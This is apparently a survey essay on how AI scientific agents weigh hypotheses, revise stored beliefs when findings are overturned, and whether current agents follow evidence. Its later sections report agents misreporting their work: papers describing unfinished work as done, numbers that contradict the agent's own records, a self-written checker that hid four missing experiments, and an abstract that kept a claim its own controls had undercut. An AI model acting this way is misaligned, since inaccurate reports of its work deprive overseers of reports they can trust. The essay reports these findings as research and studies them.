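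The comparison favours MDA in some ways. LLM-AutoSciLab's developers had tested it with more experiments per reaction, and it often failed to produce a usable equation with so few. MDA also started with nine standard mechanisms, which were the right answers for nine of the 57 reactions. But when both agents produced usable equations, MDA's squared error after 25 measurements was nearly 300 times smaller on average.

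After 15 measurements, the language model's proposals had raised MDA's pass rate by 33 percentage points compared with a version limited to the nine standard mechanisms, and by 40 points on the 48 reactions whose laws were not among the nine. An agent that started with those nine mechanisms and knew how the benchmark was built should have reserved 48/57, or 84%, of its probability for unlisted explanations.

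MDA missed the law in some cases. In one reaction, the true rate kept rising as a power of the starting material's concentration. After 15 measurements, MDA's equation had a rate that levelled off. This equation failed the test, while LLM-AutoSciLab's passed. In another reaction, MDA found the true law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, for a second reactant, the product and the acidity. The equation passed because these factors barely affected its predictions.

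The second test simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. MDA received noisy glucose and insulin readings from two six-hour episodes, chose the meals and insulin doses for four more, and then predicted the results of new combinations. It predicted glucose much better than a language model working directly from the data and better than two standard statistical methods. It only matched the statistical methods on insulin, which is easier to predict.

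By the end, one patient's best model had 99.81% of the weight. That model can't have been exactly right, because MDA's models could have at most six hidden variables and the simulator had 13. Its high weight only means that it was far better than the other models in the pool. Murphy states that the aim is to predict well rather than to recover the one true mechanism.

The third test used six simulated neurons, each with one mechanism added to a standard model. MDA chose eight patterns of electric current to inject, then predicted how the neuron would respond to new patterns. It again did better than a language model predicting directly.

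These neurons contain ion channels that open and close at random. In Murphy's comparison of two candidate mechanisms, a calculation that left this noise out of both assigned high confidence to the wrong one once the noise was large enough. A calculation that included the noise favoured the right one at every noise level. Adding more mechanisms would not have fixed the error, because they would all have shared the false assumption that the channels have no noise. A predictive check could have exposed it, since one of the noiseless models fired once where the simulated cell fired about seven times.

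Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, built a similar system that asks for new equations after every experiment instead of waiting for a failed check. In most of their tests, they hid the variable names so that the language model had to rely on the data. In one run, the true equation entered the pool only at the ninth observation and immediately ranked first. Predictions were worst when the language model saw neither the equations' weights nor their errors, so a failed check can help guide new proposals if the agent passes the details to the model.

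### EpiCompass keeps a list of what is unexplained

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a scaffold called EpiCompass, which arranges an agent's hypotheses in a tree. Each entry holds a hypothesis, its credence, and a label for each experiment marking it as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The link from a hypothesis to its revision records which conflicts the revision resolves and which results it no longer explains.

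The language model assigns the credences after reading a table of each hypothesis's prediction errors. It is instructed to prefer simpler hypotheses when the fit is similar, a preference that MDA builds into the formula for its score. As in MDA, the credences of the listed hypotheses add up to 1.

EpiCompass also gives the agent a list of open directions, which contains:

- experiments that no hypothesis explains
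- inputs that the agent has never varied, or has tried at only two values
- pairs of hypotheses that no experiment so far can separate.

The first item is a predictive check on the whole list of hypotheses. In the two-law example, the second law would still have nearly all the credence, but the reading of 20 would appear as unexplained.

When the agent proposes a hypothesis, the scaffold samples four candidates, and the language model picks the one that best opens a new direction without contradicting the evidence. The first time the agent submits an answer, it sees the complete tree and can revise the answer, submit it unchanged or run more experiments.

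The largest test was NewtonBench, in which agents must discover altered versions of physical laws, so remembering textbook formulas doesn't help. Another language model judges whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of correct formulas rose from 46.6% for a simple loop of reasoning and acting to 60.9% with EpiCompass. Adding POPPER-style falsification tests to the simple loop gave 53.7%, about half of that improvement. With two other models, EpiCompass raised the share from 37.7% to 53.0% and from 66.5% to 72.1%. Flash-Lite still found only 11.1% of the hardest laws, which were embedded in complex systems.

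On a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, the EpiCompass scaffold cut Flash-Lite's prediction error from 25.46 to 1.42. That is still poor, because always predicting the average position would score 1. Gemini 3.7 Flash's error fell from 0.121 to 0.012, but its written explanations of the laws scored slightly lower than without the scaffold.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the scaffold one after another, with Flash-Lite as the model. In each row of the table, the scaffold lacks everything removed in the rows above.

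| Version of EpiCompass | NewtonBench | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Without updating credences | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Also without the final review of the tree | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Also without choosing among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% |

The credences mattered most on the enzyme reactions, and the choice among candidates mattered most on NewtonBench. There were only 81 enzyme tasks, so the final review made a difference of just three tasks. The researchers removed the parts in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each would contribute on its own. EpiCompass's 79.0% is not comparable with MDA's 78.4%. The tasks come from the same benchmark, but EpiCompass had noiseless data, up to 60 experiments and a list of possible types of mechanism.

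### Revising beliefs is easier than finding new ones

To see which mistakes the scaffold prevented, Yu and colleagues classified the failures in 243 NewtonBench runs.

| Kind of failure | Simple loop | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent's own data don't support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Keeping a belief despite recognised conflicts | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Exploring too narrowly | 16.9% | 14.8% |

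Failures to revise a belief fell by more than a third, but failures of exploration fell only from about 41 runs to 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can learn from the list of open directions that something is unexplained or that it has never varied the temperature, but not which law to try next.

The agents also proposed few hypotheses. In the simple loop, they averaged at most 1.2 rounds of proposing hypotheses per run on NewtonBench and the enzyme tasks. EpiCompass raised Flash-Lite's averages to only 1.5 and 1.9. If the tree contains a single hypothesis, its credence must be 1 whatever the evidence, so only the conflict labels and the list of unexplained results can show that it is wrong.

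### Computed weights or assigned credences

MDA can compute its weights because every hypothesis is an equation that predicts numbers. Anyone with the data, the equations and the assumptions about noise can repeat the calculation. MDA couldn't weigh the claim that a compound protects yeast by feeding the cells until somebody had written a model of how yeast grow with and without that food. A language model can assign a credence to that claim straight away, but nothing guarantees that the number is calibrated or that it changes by the right amount with new evidence.

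Computed weights also depend on choices. Some versions of MDA average an equation's fit over the range of values its constants could take, and the language model may set that range after seeing the data. Murphy warns that a narrow range around the best fit can inflate the weight. A range ten times narrower can raise the weight almost tenfold without improving any prediction.

Yuh and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement by giving Claude Opus 5.5 and a numerical program the same 20 observations and 12 equations, one of which was right. The table shows how often each picked the right equation.

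| Benchmark | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| BoxingGym | 63.0% | 18.5% |
| Forces and motion | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| NewtonBench | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| All runs | 84.8% | 79.3% |

The program did better than the language model overall and much better on two benchmarks, but the language model did clearly better on NewtonBench. Calculation is therefore not always the better way to judge hypotheses, even when they are equations. The right answer was always on the list, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better at noticing when it is missing.

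EpiCompass's credences have not been tested on verbal hypotheses, where an agent would need them most. The hypotheses in all three of its benchmarks were executable, so a program could have computed weights for them, as MDA does. For a verbal claim about yeast, the language model would also have to judge whether each experiment supports or contradicts the claim, and a mistake could keep an unexplained result off the list.

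## How should stored knowledge change when a finding is overturned?

Suppose an agent ran an assay, a test of whether compounds help yeast grow in acid, and found that compound X protects yeast. Months later, the laboratory learns that a buffer, which neutralises acid, had got into an unknown share of the wells. X may have looked protective only because its wells contained buffer. By then, the agent has stored five more conclusions that relied on the assay. (The example is invented.)

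| Later conclusion | What it rests on | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compound Y also protects yeast | The assay alone | Withdraw it |
| The laboratory should order a large batch of Y | The conclusion about Y | Stop the order and reconsider |
| X gets into yeast cells | At first the assay, later a direct measurement | Keep it, citing the measurement |
| Gene G helps yeast tolerate acid | The assay and a weak published correlation | Keep it with a lower credence |
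| Compound Z does not protect yeast | The assay alone | Reopen the question |

The last row is easy to overlook. Z may have looked useless because the untreated yeast in the comparison was growing in buffer. Losing the evidence for a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. In the first yeast example, a positive test raised a credence from 0.2 to 0.67, and a negative one would have lowered it to 0.05. If the assay is worthless, the credences in X and Z should both return to 0.2, which means lowering the credence in X and raising the one in Z.

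Suppose the prior for gene G was also 0.2, the correlation doubled the odds and the assay multiplied them by eight, raising the credence to 0.8. Without the assay, the credence should be 0.33, but the agent can work this out only if it stored the two factors separately. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) similarly criticises memory systems that store a single confidence score, because when the score drops, the system can't reconstruct why.

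### Giving up as little as possible

The dominant theory of rational belief change comes from *On the logic of theory change* by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), and is called AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations. An agent can add a sentence, withdraw one, or *revise*, which means adding a sentence and removing enough others to stay consistent. Withdrawal has six basic postulates:

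- **Closure.** The remaining set still includes all its logical consequences.
- **Success.** The withdrawn sentence is gone, unless it is a logical truth.
- **Inclusion.** Nothing new enters the set.
- **Vacuity.** Withdrawing something the agent didn't believe changes nothing.
- **Extensionality.** Logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment.
- **Recovery.** Adding the sentence back restores all the original beliefs.

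Recovery is meant to ensure that the agent gives up as little as possible, but there may be several ways to do that. Suppose the agent believes that the assay was sound and that, if it was sound, X protects yeast. A separate trial then shows that X doesn't. Dropping either belief would remove the contradiction, and logic alone doesn't determine which one should go. One solution is to rank beliefs by *entrenchment*, their value for further inquiry, and give up the least entrenched first. A law of chemistry would normally outrank a single assay.

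Recovery can restore beliefs that the new evidence doesn't support. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

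The same thing could happen in the laboratory. Suppose the agent withdraws even the claim that at least one of X and Y protects yeast, and a clean test of the two mixed together then shows that at least one does. Recovery would restore the belief that both do. This is because the agent originally believed "if at least one protects yeast, both do", which follows from believing that both do, and it never had to give that up.

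An agent can avoid this by storing a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs that have their own support. Derived beliefs then disappear when they lose their basis. Two agents with the same beliefs can still react differently when a finding is overturned. Suppose both believe that X and Y protect yeast, but one tested each compound in a separate assay, while the other tested only X and inferred that Y works from a rule that the two work or fail together. If the test of X turns out to be worthless, the first agent keeps its belief about Y and the second loses it.

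AGM has other limits as a guide for a laboratory. Its standard form of revision always accepts new information, so an agent that followed it would believe any report of contamination. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) adds that the original postulates constrain repeated changes too little. AGM also treats each sentence as either in the belief set or not, so it cannot represent lower confidence in the claim about gene G.

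### Storing the reasons

*Truth maintenance systems* are programs that record the justifications for each belief in a problem-solving program. The kind that Jon Doyle developed in 1979 also marks each belief "in" or "out". When a belief loses its last justification, the system marks it "out", along with any beliefs that depended on it alone.

De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the yeast example, the label for "Y protects yeast" would contain one set, {the assay was sound}. The label for "X gets into cells" would contain two, {the assay was sound} and {the direct measurement was sound}. If the assay turns out to be unsound, the program removes every set that includes it, which leaves the claim about X supported only by {the direct measurement was sound} and the claim about Y with no support.

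These labels let a program work with contradictory assumptions, because a contradiction affects only the conclusions that depend on it. De Kleer had used this method to find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption was that one component worked, and the best next measurement was the one that gave the most information about which assumptions held. A laboratory with a contradictory result could use the same method to decide whether to check the assay or the incubator.

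Truth maintenance needs a record of the reasons for each conclusion. In the classical programs, a rule-based problem solver supplied these reasons, but a language model can reach a conclusion without recording what it relied on.

### When contamination is only suspected

The laboratory may find only a faint trace of buffer. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats a piece of evidence as certain once it has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a more general rule, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for evidence that remains uncertain. For the assay, it is

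new credence in X = P(X if sound) × new P(sound) + P(X if contaminated) × new P(contaminated)

Suppose the trace raises the agent's credence in contamination from 0.05 to 0.7. Its credence in X is 0.67 if the assay was sound and 0.2 if it was contaminated, so its overall credence in X falls from 0.64 to 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. Its credence that Z protects yeast rises from 0.06 to 0.16. If a conclusive test later clears the assay, the credence in X should go back to 0.67. An agent that had stored only the 0.34 couldn't make this correction.

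The agent also needs to record that X and Y depend on the same assay. If Y has the same credences as X, the chance that both protect yeast is 0.3 × 0.67² + 0.7 × 0.2², or about 16%, because a sound assay would support both. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.34 gives only 12% because it treats the two findings as independent. If a clean test then proves that X works, the original assay looks more trustworthy, and the credence in Y should rise from 0.34 to 0.47 without a new test of Y.

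Jeffrey's rule assumes that the new evidence bears on X only through the state of the assay. If the laboratory found the problem by repeating the test in clean wells, and the yeast died despite X, that result would also be direct evidence against X. Even when the assumption holds, the rule is not always safe. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) shows that some sequences of uncertain observations can foreseeably lead an agent astray, even though none of them is misleading.

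### Corrections in a model's weights

How easily an agent can apply these rules depends on where it keeps its knowledge. Some knowledge is in the base model's weights, where no record connects a belief to its sources. *Knowledge editing* methods change individual facts by adjusting the weights, but related facts often don't change to match.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince to explain the standard test. If an edit changes who Prince's sibling is, the model should also give the new answer when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 such edits, and all three scored zero on this kind of question. They scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on facts that follow logically from the edit.

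The edits also damaged other knowledge. On one test of facts that should have stayed the same, a method called MEMIT scored 0.07, while the other two methods scored 1. All three scored 0.6 or less on another test, which checked whether other facts about the same subject were unchanged.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.33 and 0.50 on logical consequences for two models of a different type, but these scores are based on only nine and eight successful edits. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to make edits spread to related facts.

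These tests replace one fact with another. When an assay turns out to be contaminated, the model should instead stop believing that Y works without starting to believe that it doesn't. A method could pass every test about Prince's sibling and still be unable to do this.

### Corrections in notes and graphs

An agent can more easily correct written notes that it retrieves when needed. But if it deletes the note about the assay, the note about Y will remain unless the two are linked. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) observes that the usual tests of agent memory check what an agent can recall, not whether a memory is still safe to act on.

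Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* on 50 cases they wrote based on interaction data. In one example, a user who had been free on Friday afternoon mentions a flight at that time. The agent should drop its belief that a 3 pm meeting is feasible, even though nobody has mentioned the meeting. The table gives each system's F1 score, which is high only if the system withdraws most of the conclusions it should and few others.

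| Memory system | One step from the change | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar notes | 20.8% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Mem0, which consolidates notes | 65.1% | 47.2% | 30.8% |
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% |

StateGraph stores the dependencies between conclusions as a graph. To find them, it uses a language model to judge whether a conclusion would still hold if a given premise failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the conclusion would fail, and weak if the premise only contributes to its support.

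When a premise is lost, StateGraph withdraws strictly dependent conclusions unless they have other support, and marks weakly dependent ones as uncertain. The table of yeast conclusions follows this rule for Y, the order, X entering cells and gene G. When Wang and colleagues changed the rule to withdraw every dependent conclusion that the program reached, the rate of wrongful withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

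The results are preliminary. Only ten of the cases involved three or more steps, and the researchers no longer have a record of how many times they ran each system. StateGraph's candidate links included only 62.5% of the true dependencies, so it could easily miss the link between the assay and the order for Y. The same language model proposes the links and checks them, so it may repeat its own mistakes. *PACMI* (2026), a similar system, avoided the problem in its benchmark by having people supply the links.

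*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) used real retractions. Claude Sonnet read 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of them retracted, and extracted 2,784 claims. The resulting graph also contained more than 21,000 other items, including inferred links, summaries and decisions that two names meant the same thing. An item counted as contaminated if it no longer followed from the remaining abstracts. For items written by the language model, this meant that the model reproduced the item in at most one of five attempts without the retracted papers.

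Before any cleaning, 32.2% of 300 searches returned at least one contaminated item in the top ten results. Deleting only the claims taken directly from retracted papers, as existing systems do, reduced that share to 28.0%.

Choudhary's system also made the model write a *receipt* as it created each item. A receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own, much like one of de Kleer's labels. Using the receipts to decide what to delete reduced the share of contaminated searches to 0.8%. Ignoring the receipts for summaries, and deleting every summary that drew on a retracted paper, reduced it to 0.4%. Searches still found 99.9% of what a perfect clean-up would have returned.

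The receipts for summaries were unreliable. In ten further tests with randomly chosen papers removed, 41% of these receipts wrongly implied that a summary could stay, compared with 18% of the receipts for merged names. This was partly because each summary had several sentences but only one list of evidence, so the whole summary could be kept when only one sentence still had support. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, 100% of the receipts were right in one test and 88% in another. An agent should therefore store narrow claims, each with its own evidence.

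A clean graph can still contain retracted claims if the model learned them during training. Choudhary's check would count such a claim as sound whenever the model could reproduce it from memory, even if no remaining paper supported it.

### Corrections in executable models

A correction spreads most reliably when the agent's knowledge consists of equations fitted to data. The agent can delete the contaminated readings, refit every equation and recalculate every weight. In the earlier example of two yeast models, one growth result raised a model's weight from 0.6 to 0.82, so deleting that result returns the weight to exactly 0.6. Choudhary points out that rebuilding is an exact way to remove a source when the process is deterministic.

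Refitting does not restore the list of candidate equations. If contaminated readings had made the true equation look bad, the Model Discovery Agent might have dropped it from its pool and added equations invented to explain the buffer. The agent would have to bring back the discarded equations before refitting. The contaminated readings would also have influenced which experiments it ran later. Those results would still be valid, but they might not be the most useful for the remaining questions. Refitting also cannot correct a verbal claim that nobody has turned into a model.

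### Keeping claims provisional

*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent, StatefulDiscovery, that records its unfinished conclusions while it explores a dataset. For each pattern it investigates, the agent stores a main hypothesis, rival explanations, and checks for artefacts and robustness. After the analyses, the language model marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive, and records its confidence and any remaining concerns.

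One dataset showed an association between feminine hurricane names and deaths. AutoDiscovery tested separate hypotheses about how names, air pressure and damage were related. StatefulDiscovery connected the association to a rival explanation, that several catastrophic storms happened to occur in the 1960s, when all hurricanes had female names.

StatefulDiscovery also aims to keep the wording of a claim within the scope of its evidence, which would limit the damage from the contaminated assay. "Yeast with X grew better than untreated yeast on this plate" is still true after the laboratory finds the buffer, but "X protects yeast from acid" has lost its support. However, the system lets the language model choose the wording, and strictly requires only that every final claim link to an analysis that the agent ran.

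Any serious concern, or "red flag", caps confidence in a hypothesis at 0.6. This cap is a crude substitute for calculating a credence. With a 70% chance of contamination, Jeffrey's rule gave X a credence of 0.34, but the cap would still allow 0.6.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 datasets, mostly from biology and social science, with up to 40 code executions for each. All the agents used the model Qwen3.5-plus. A second language model rated every claim from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis supported it and for how much it added to a basic first analysis. In the table, a good claim is one that scored at least 4 on both ratings.

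| System | Claims | Good claims | Average support | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 64 (24.5%) | 3.76 | 3.09 |
| The same system without its stored record | 184 | 24 (13.0%) | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| SAGA, which develops its own goals | 250 | 52 (20.8%) | 3.80 | 2.66 |
| Plain coding agent | 381 | 47 (12.3%) | 4.22 | 2.47 |
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 36 (9.3%) | 3.70 | 2.59 |
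| OpenEvolve, which evolves analysis programs | 351 | 16 (4.6%) | 4.78 | 1.44 |

Without the stored record, the share of good claims fell by almost half. StatefulDiscovery's lead over SAGA in that share is small enough to be due to chance, although the judging model rated StatefulDiscovery's full set of claims better on 31 of the 40 datasets and SAGA's better on two. The plain agent's claims had better support on average, partly because modest claims are easier to support. OpenEvolve's claims had the best support, but most were simple associations or descriptive statistics.

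The ratings measure whether a claim matches its analysis, not whether it is true. They also came from a language model, although its support ratings were within one point of the average human rating in 86% of the cases checked. Chen and colleagues call the claims "evidence-calibrated", but they did not measure how well calibrated the system's confidences were or test what happens when a stored finding is overturned.

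### What to keep and what to delete

An agent that had deleted its record of compound Z after the assay could not reopen the question, or restore X if the report of contamination turned out to be wrong. *PACMI* points out that a superseded record can still be the right answer to a question about the past, such as why the laboratory ordered compound Y in March.

When an agent retrieves everything, useful findings can get lost among old ones. AutoDiscovery's model did no better when it saw all its earlier findings than when it saw only the most similar ones. Records of dependence can also grow quickly, since 20 assumptions can form more than a million sets. Choudhary's system keeps at most eight sets of evidence for each item. If the receipts are right, this limit can cause the system to delete an item that still has support, but never to keep an item that has lost its support.

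Storage is a smaller problem, since listing alternative sets of evidence took up only about 10% of Choudhary's graph. An agent can therefore keep withdrawn findings but leave them out of ordinary searches. *TRACE* (2026) similarly excludes invalidated items from current use but still treats them as possibly correct about the past. Rejected hypotheses also need a link to the evidence against them, so that when the assay fails, the agent can find everything it rejected because of the assay, including Z.

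An agent can safely delete anything it can recompute exactly, such as averages and fitted constants, as long as it keeps the data and the code. A language model's summaries can't be recomputed exactly. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions had no summaries in common. They differed in 29,475 items overall, almost five times as many as changed when the retracted papers were left out.

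An agent may also run out of time or money before it has checked everything that depended on an overturned finding. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the unresolved checks and including them in the next revision. Otherwise, the agent could withdraw its claim about Y and still let the order go through.

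## Do today's agents change their minds when the evidence tells them to?

Storing the reasons for each conclusion helps only if the agent revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. They looked for such revisions in a sample of the *traces*, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote, did and observed. In 68% of the sampled traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it.

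### What the traces contain

Four of the eight domains are workflows, in which the method is known and the agent has to carry it out correctly: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, training a program to predict a property of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three others require the agent to form and test hypotheses about something hidden: the structure of a molecule (the problem DENDRAL was built to solve), the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

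In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, heat the sample, spin it in a centrifuge or hold it in a flame. A program uses thermodynamic data to compute the results, so the agent can try any sequence of tests. But the sample is small, and the hardest version has 15 or more candidate ions, some of which react in similar ways, so the agent has to choose tests that distinguish between them.

The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. They did well on workflows with clear instructions and worse on the hypothesis-driven tasks. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest ion and molecule tasks. In those two domains, the chance of succeeding in all of four to six repeated runs was below 5%, roughly as expected if each run had an even chance of success.

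To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of each trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and then link the steps that depended on one another. For example, if an agent tests a hypothesis, gets a contrary result and changes the hypothesis, the links show a revision driven by refutation.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
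| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers a result and carries on without using it | 68% |
| It forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| It states a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Contrary evidence leads it to revise a belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of results that went unused. An agent that gathered ten results per run and had a one-in-nine chance of overlooking each would overlook at least one in 69% of its runs. Some results may also be harmless to ignore, such as a message that a file has been saved. The share of traces with an unused result ranged from 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks to 82% in the workflows.

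An agent whose first hypothesis is right may have nothing to revise, so the 71% of traces without an update shouldn't be read as a failure rate. Updates appeared in 29% of traces and revisions prompted by contrary evidence in 26%, so most agents that changed their minds seem to have had a reason to. The figures for testing are more worrying. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, 63% of traces contained a hypothesis that the agent never set out to test, and agents used several tests on one hypothesis in at most 10% of traces in any group of tasks. The agents reasoned in much the same way whether they were running a simulation or identifying ions.

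One of the three models tested also did the labelling. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators agreed with each other. The models' age is a bigger limitation, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by changing the data and checking whether the answers changed too. Their main test has 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. They made three kinds of altered dataset:

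- **Shuffled.** The cells and genes are in a different order, so the right answer stays the same.
- **Withdrawn.** The evidence for the right answer is missing, for example because the researchers have deleted a gene.
- **Reversed.** The data support a different answer, for example because the researchers have swapped the measurements of two genes.

For each question, they chose a statistic in advance and used it to confirm that every edit had the intended effect.

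One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The textbook answer is PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed the gene was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

The table gives results for six agents. Its last column is the share of runs in which the agent answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the reversal.

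| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversal | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni, a biology scaffold | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

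The first three agents ran in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold. On average, their answers followed the reversal in 61% of runs and stayed the same in 30%. In the remaining runs, they chose a third answer or gave none. Shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

When the evidence was missing, only 35% of the Claude Code runs reported that the data could not settle the question, and 84% of the runs that reported this still gave the original answer. The forced-choice question was part of the problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents gave the original answer less than half as often and were no less accurate on the intact data. The extra option did not help with reversed data, which do support an answer.

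Keeping an answer despite contrary data can be reasonable. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a textbook fact, and a dataset contradicts it with a likelihood ratio of eight. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 12:1, so the credence should still be about 0.93. But a scientist would mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. Even when the altered data looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed reversals only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

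Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With data, it barely changed, so the agents were able to do the analysis. They now followed the reversal in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the names shown. Hiding the names may have removed other clues too, but the result suggests that the models' prior knowledge had been interfering with their use of the data.

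Haiku, the least accurate of the six agents, scored highest at following evidence (last column), partly because, when the evidence disappeared, it often changed its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that required agents to report the missing evidence, all six scored between 17% and 28%.

The sample is small. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled with a simple statistic, and the original data did not support the official answer to four of those. Each agent except the one in Biomni attempted the remaining 18 three times, but repeated runs on one question are not independent. The 61% could therefore easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

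### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Following the evidence in a long project may mean abandoning days of work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. The scientists also specified what a successful follow-up must contain. The 15 projects are all computational, in subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted every project with no time limit. If an agent judged its work incomplete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times.

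None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 described work as done that the agent had not completed. The standard is strict, since one failed item is enough to reject a paper. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 97.8% of the integrity items and passed the whole check on 11 of its 15 papers. It also judged every paper, including its own.

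Lee and colleagues inspected the traces of 64 submissions by hand. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to run four types of experiment at two settings, but its launch program left out one setting. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never been run.

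In 34 of the 64 traces, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but did not go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the standard one on part of a dataset but did worse on the full dataset. It tried at length to improve the method, then acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. It revised its belief about the method and reported the failure, but did not change its plan.

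These counts may not represent the newest models. Lee and colleagues write that their sample spans all nine agents, but also that they drew it from 105 submissions, which is how many seven agents would produce. Their description of the set-up lists only seven models and leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which satisfied the most items.

A smaller study found the same habit and described it in more detail. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and $3,000 for model calls. The reviewers, who knew that AI had written the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out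 of 6.

The agents had received many of the same criticisms earlier from automated reviewing tools, and had responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

Agents seem to correct a claim more readily than they change direction. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had planned control tests, such as scrambling its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent items in its data. The scrambled embeddings changed the outcome as much as the real ones, so the improvement could not be credited to the embeddings. The agent still presented the improvement in its draft's abstract, ignoring a rule it had written before seeing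 the results. It withdrew the claim after a reviewer reran the analysis and pointed out the problem. Across five drafts, the agents adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms in full and 11 in part.

### A community of 936 agents

The largest experiment with scientific agents so far gives a more favourable picture of self-correction. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the study and published it in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) describes the set-up in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared chat rooms and a server for publishing papers. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents did the rest. They produced 936 studies, most of which trained or examined small language models. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

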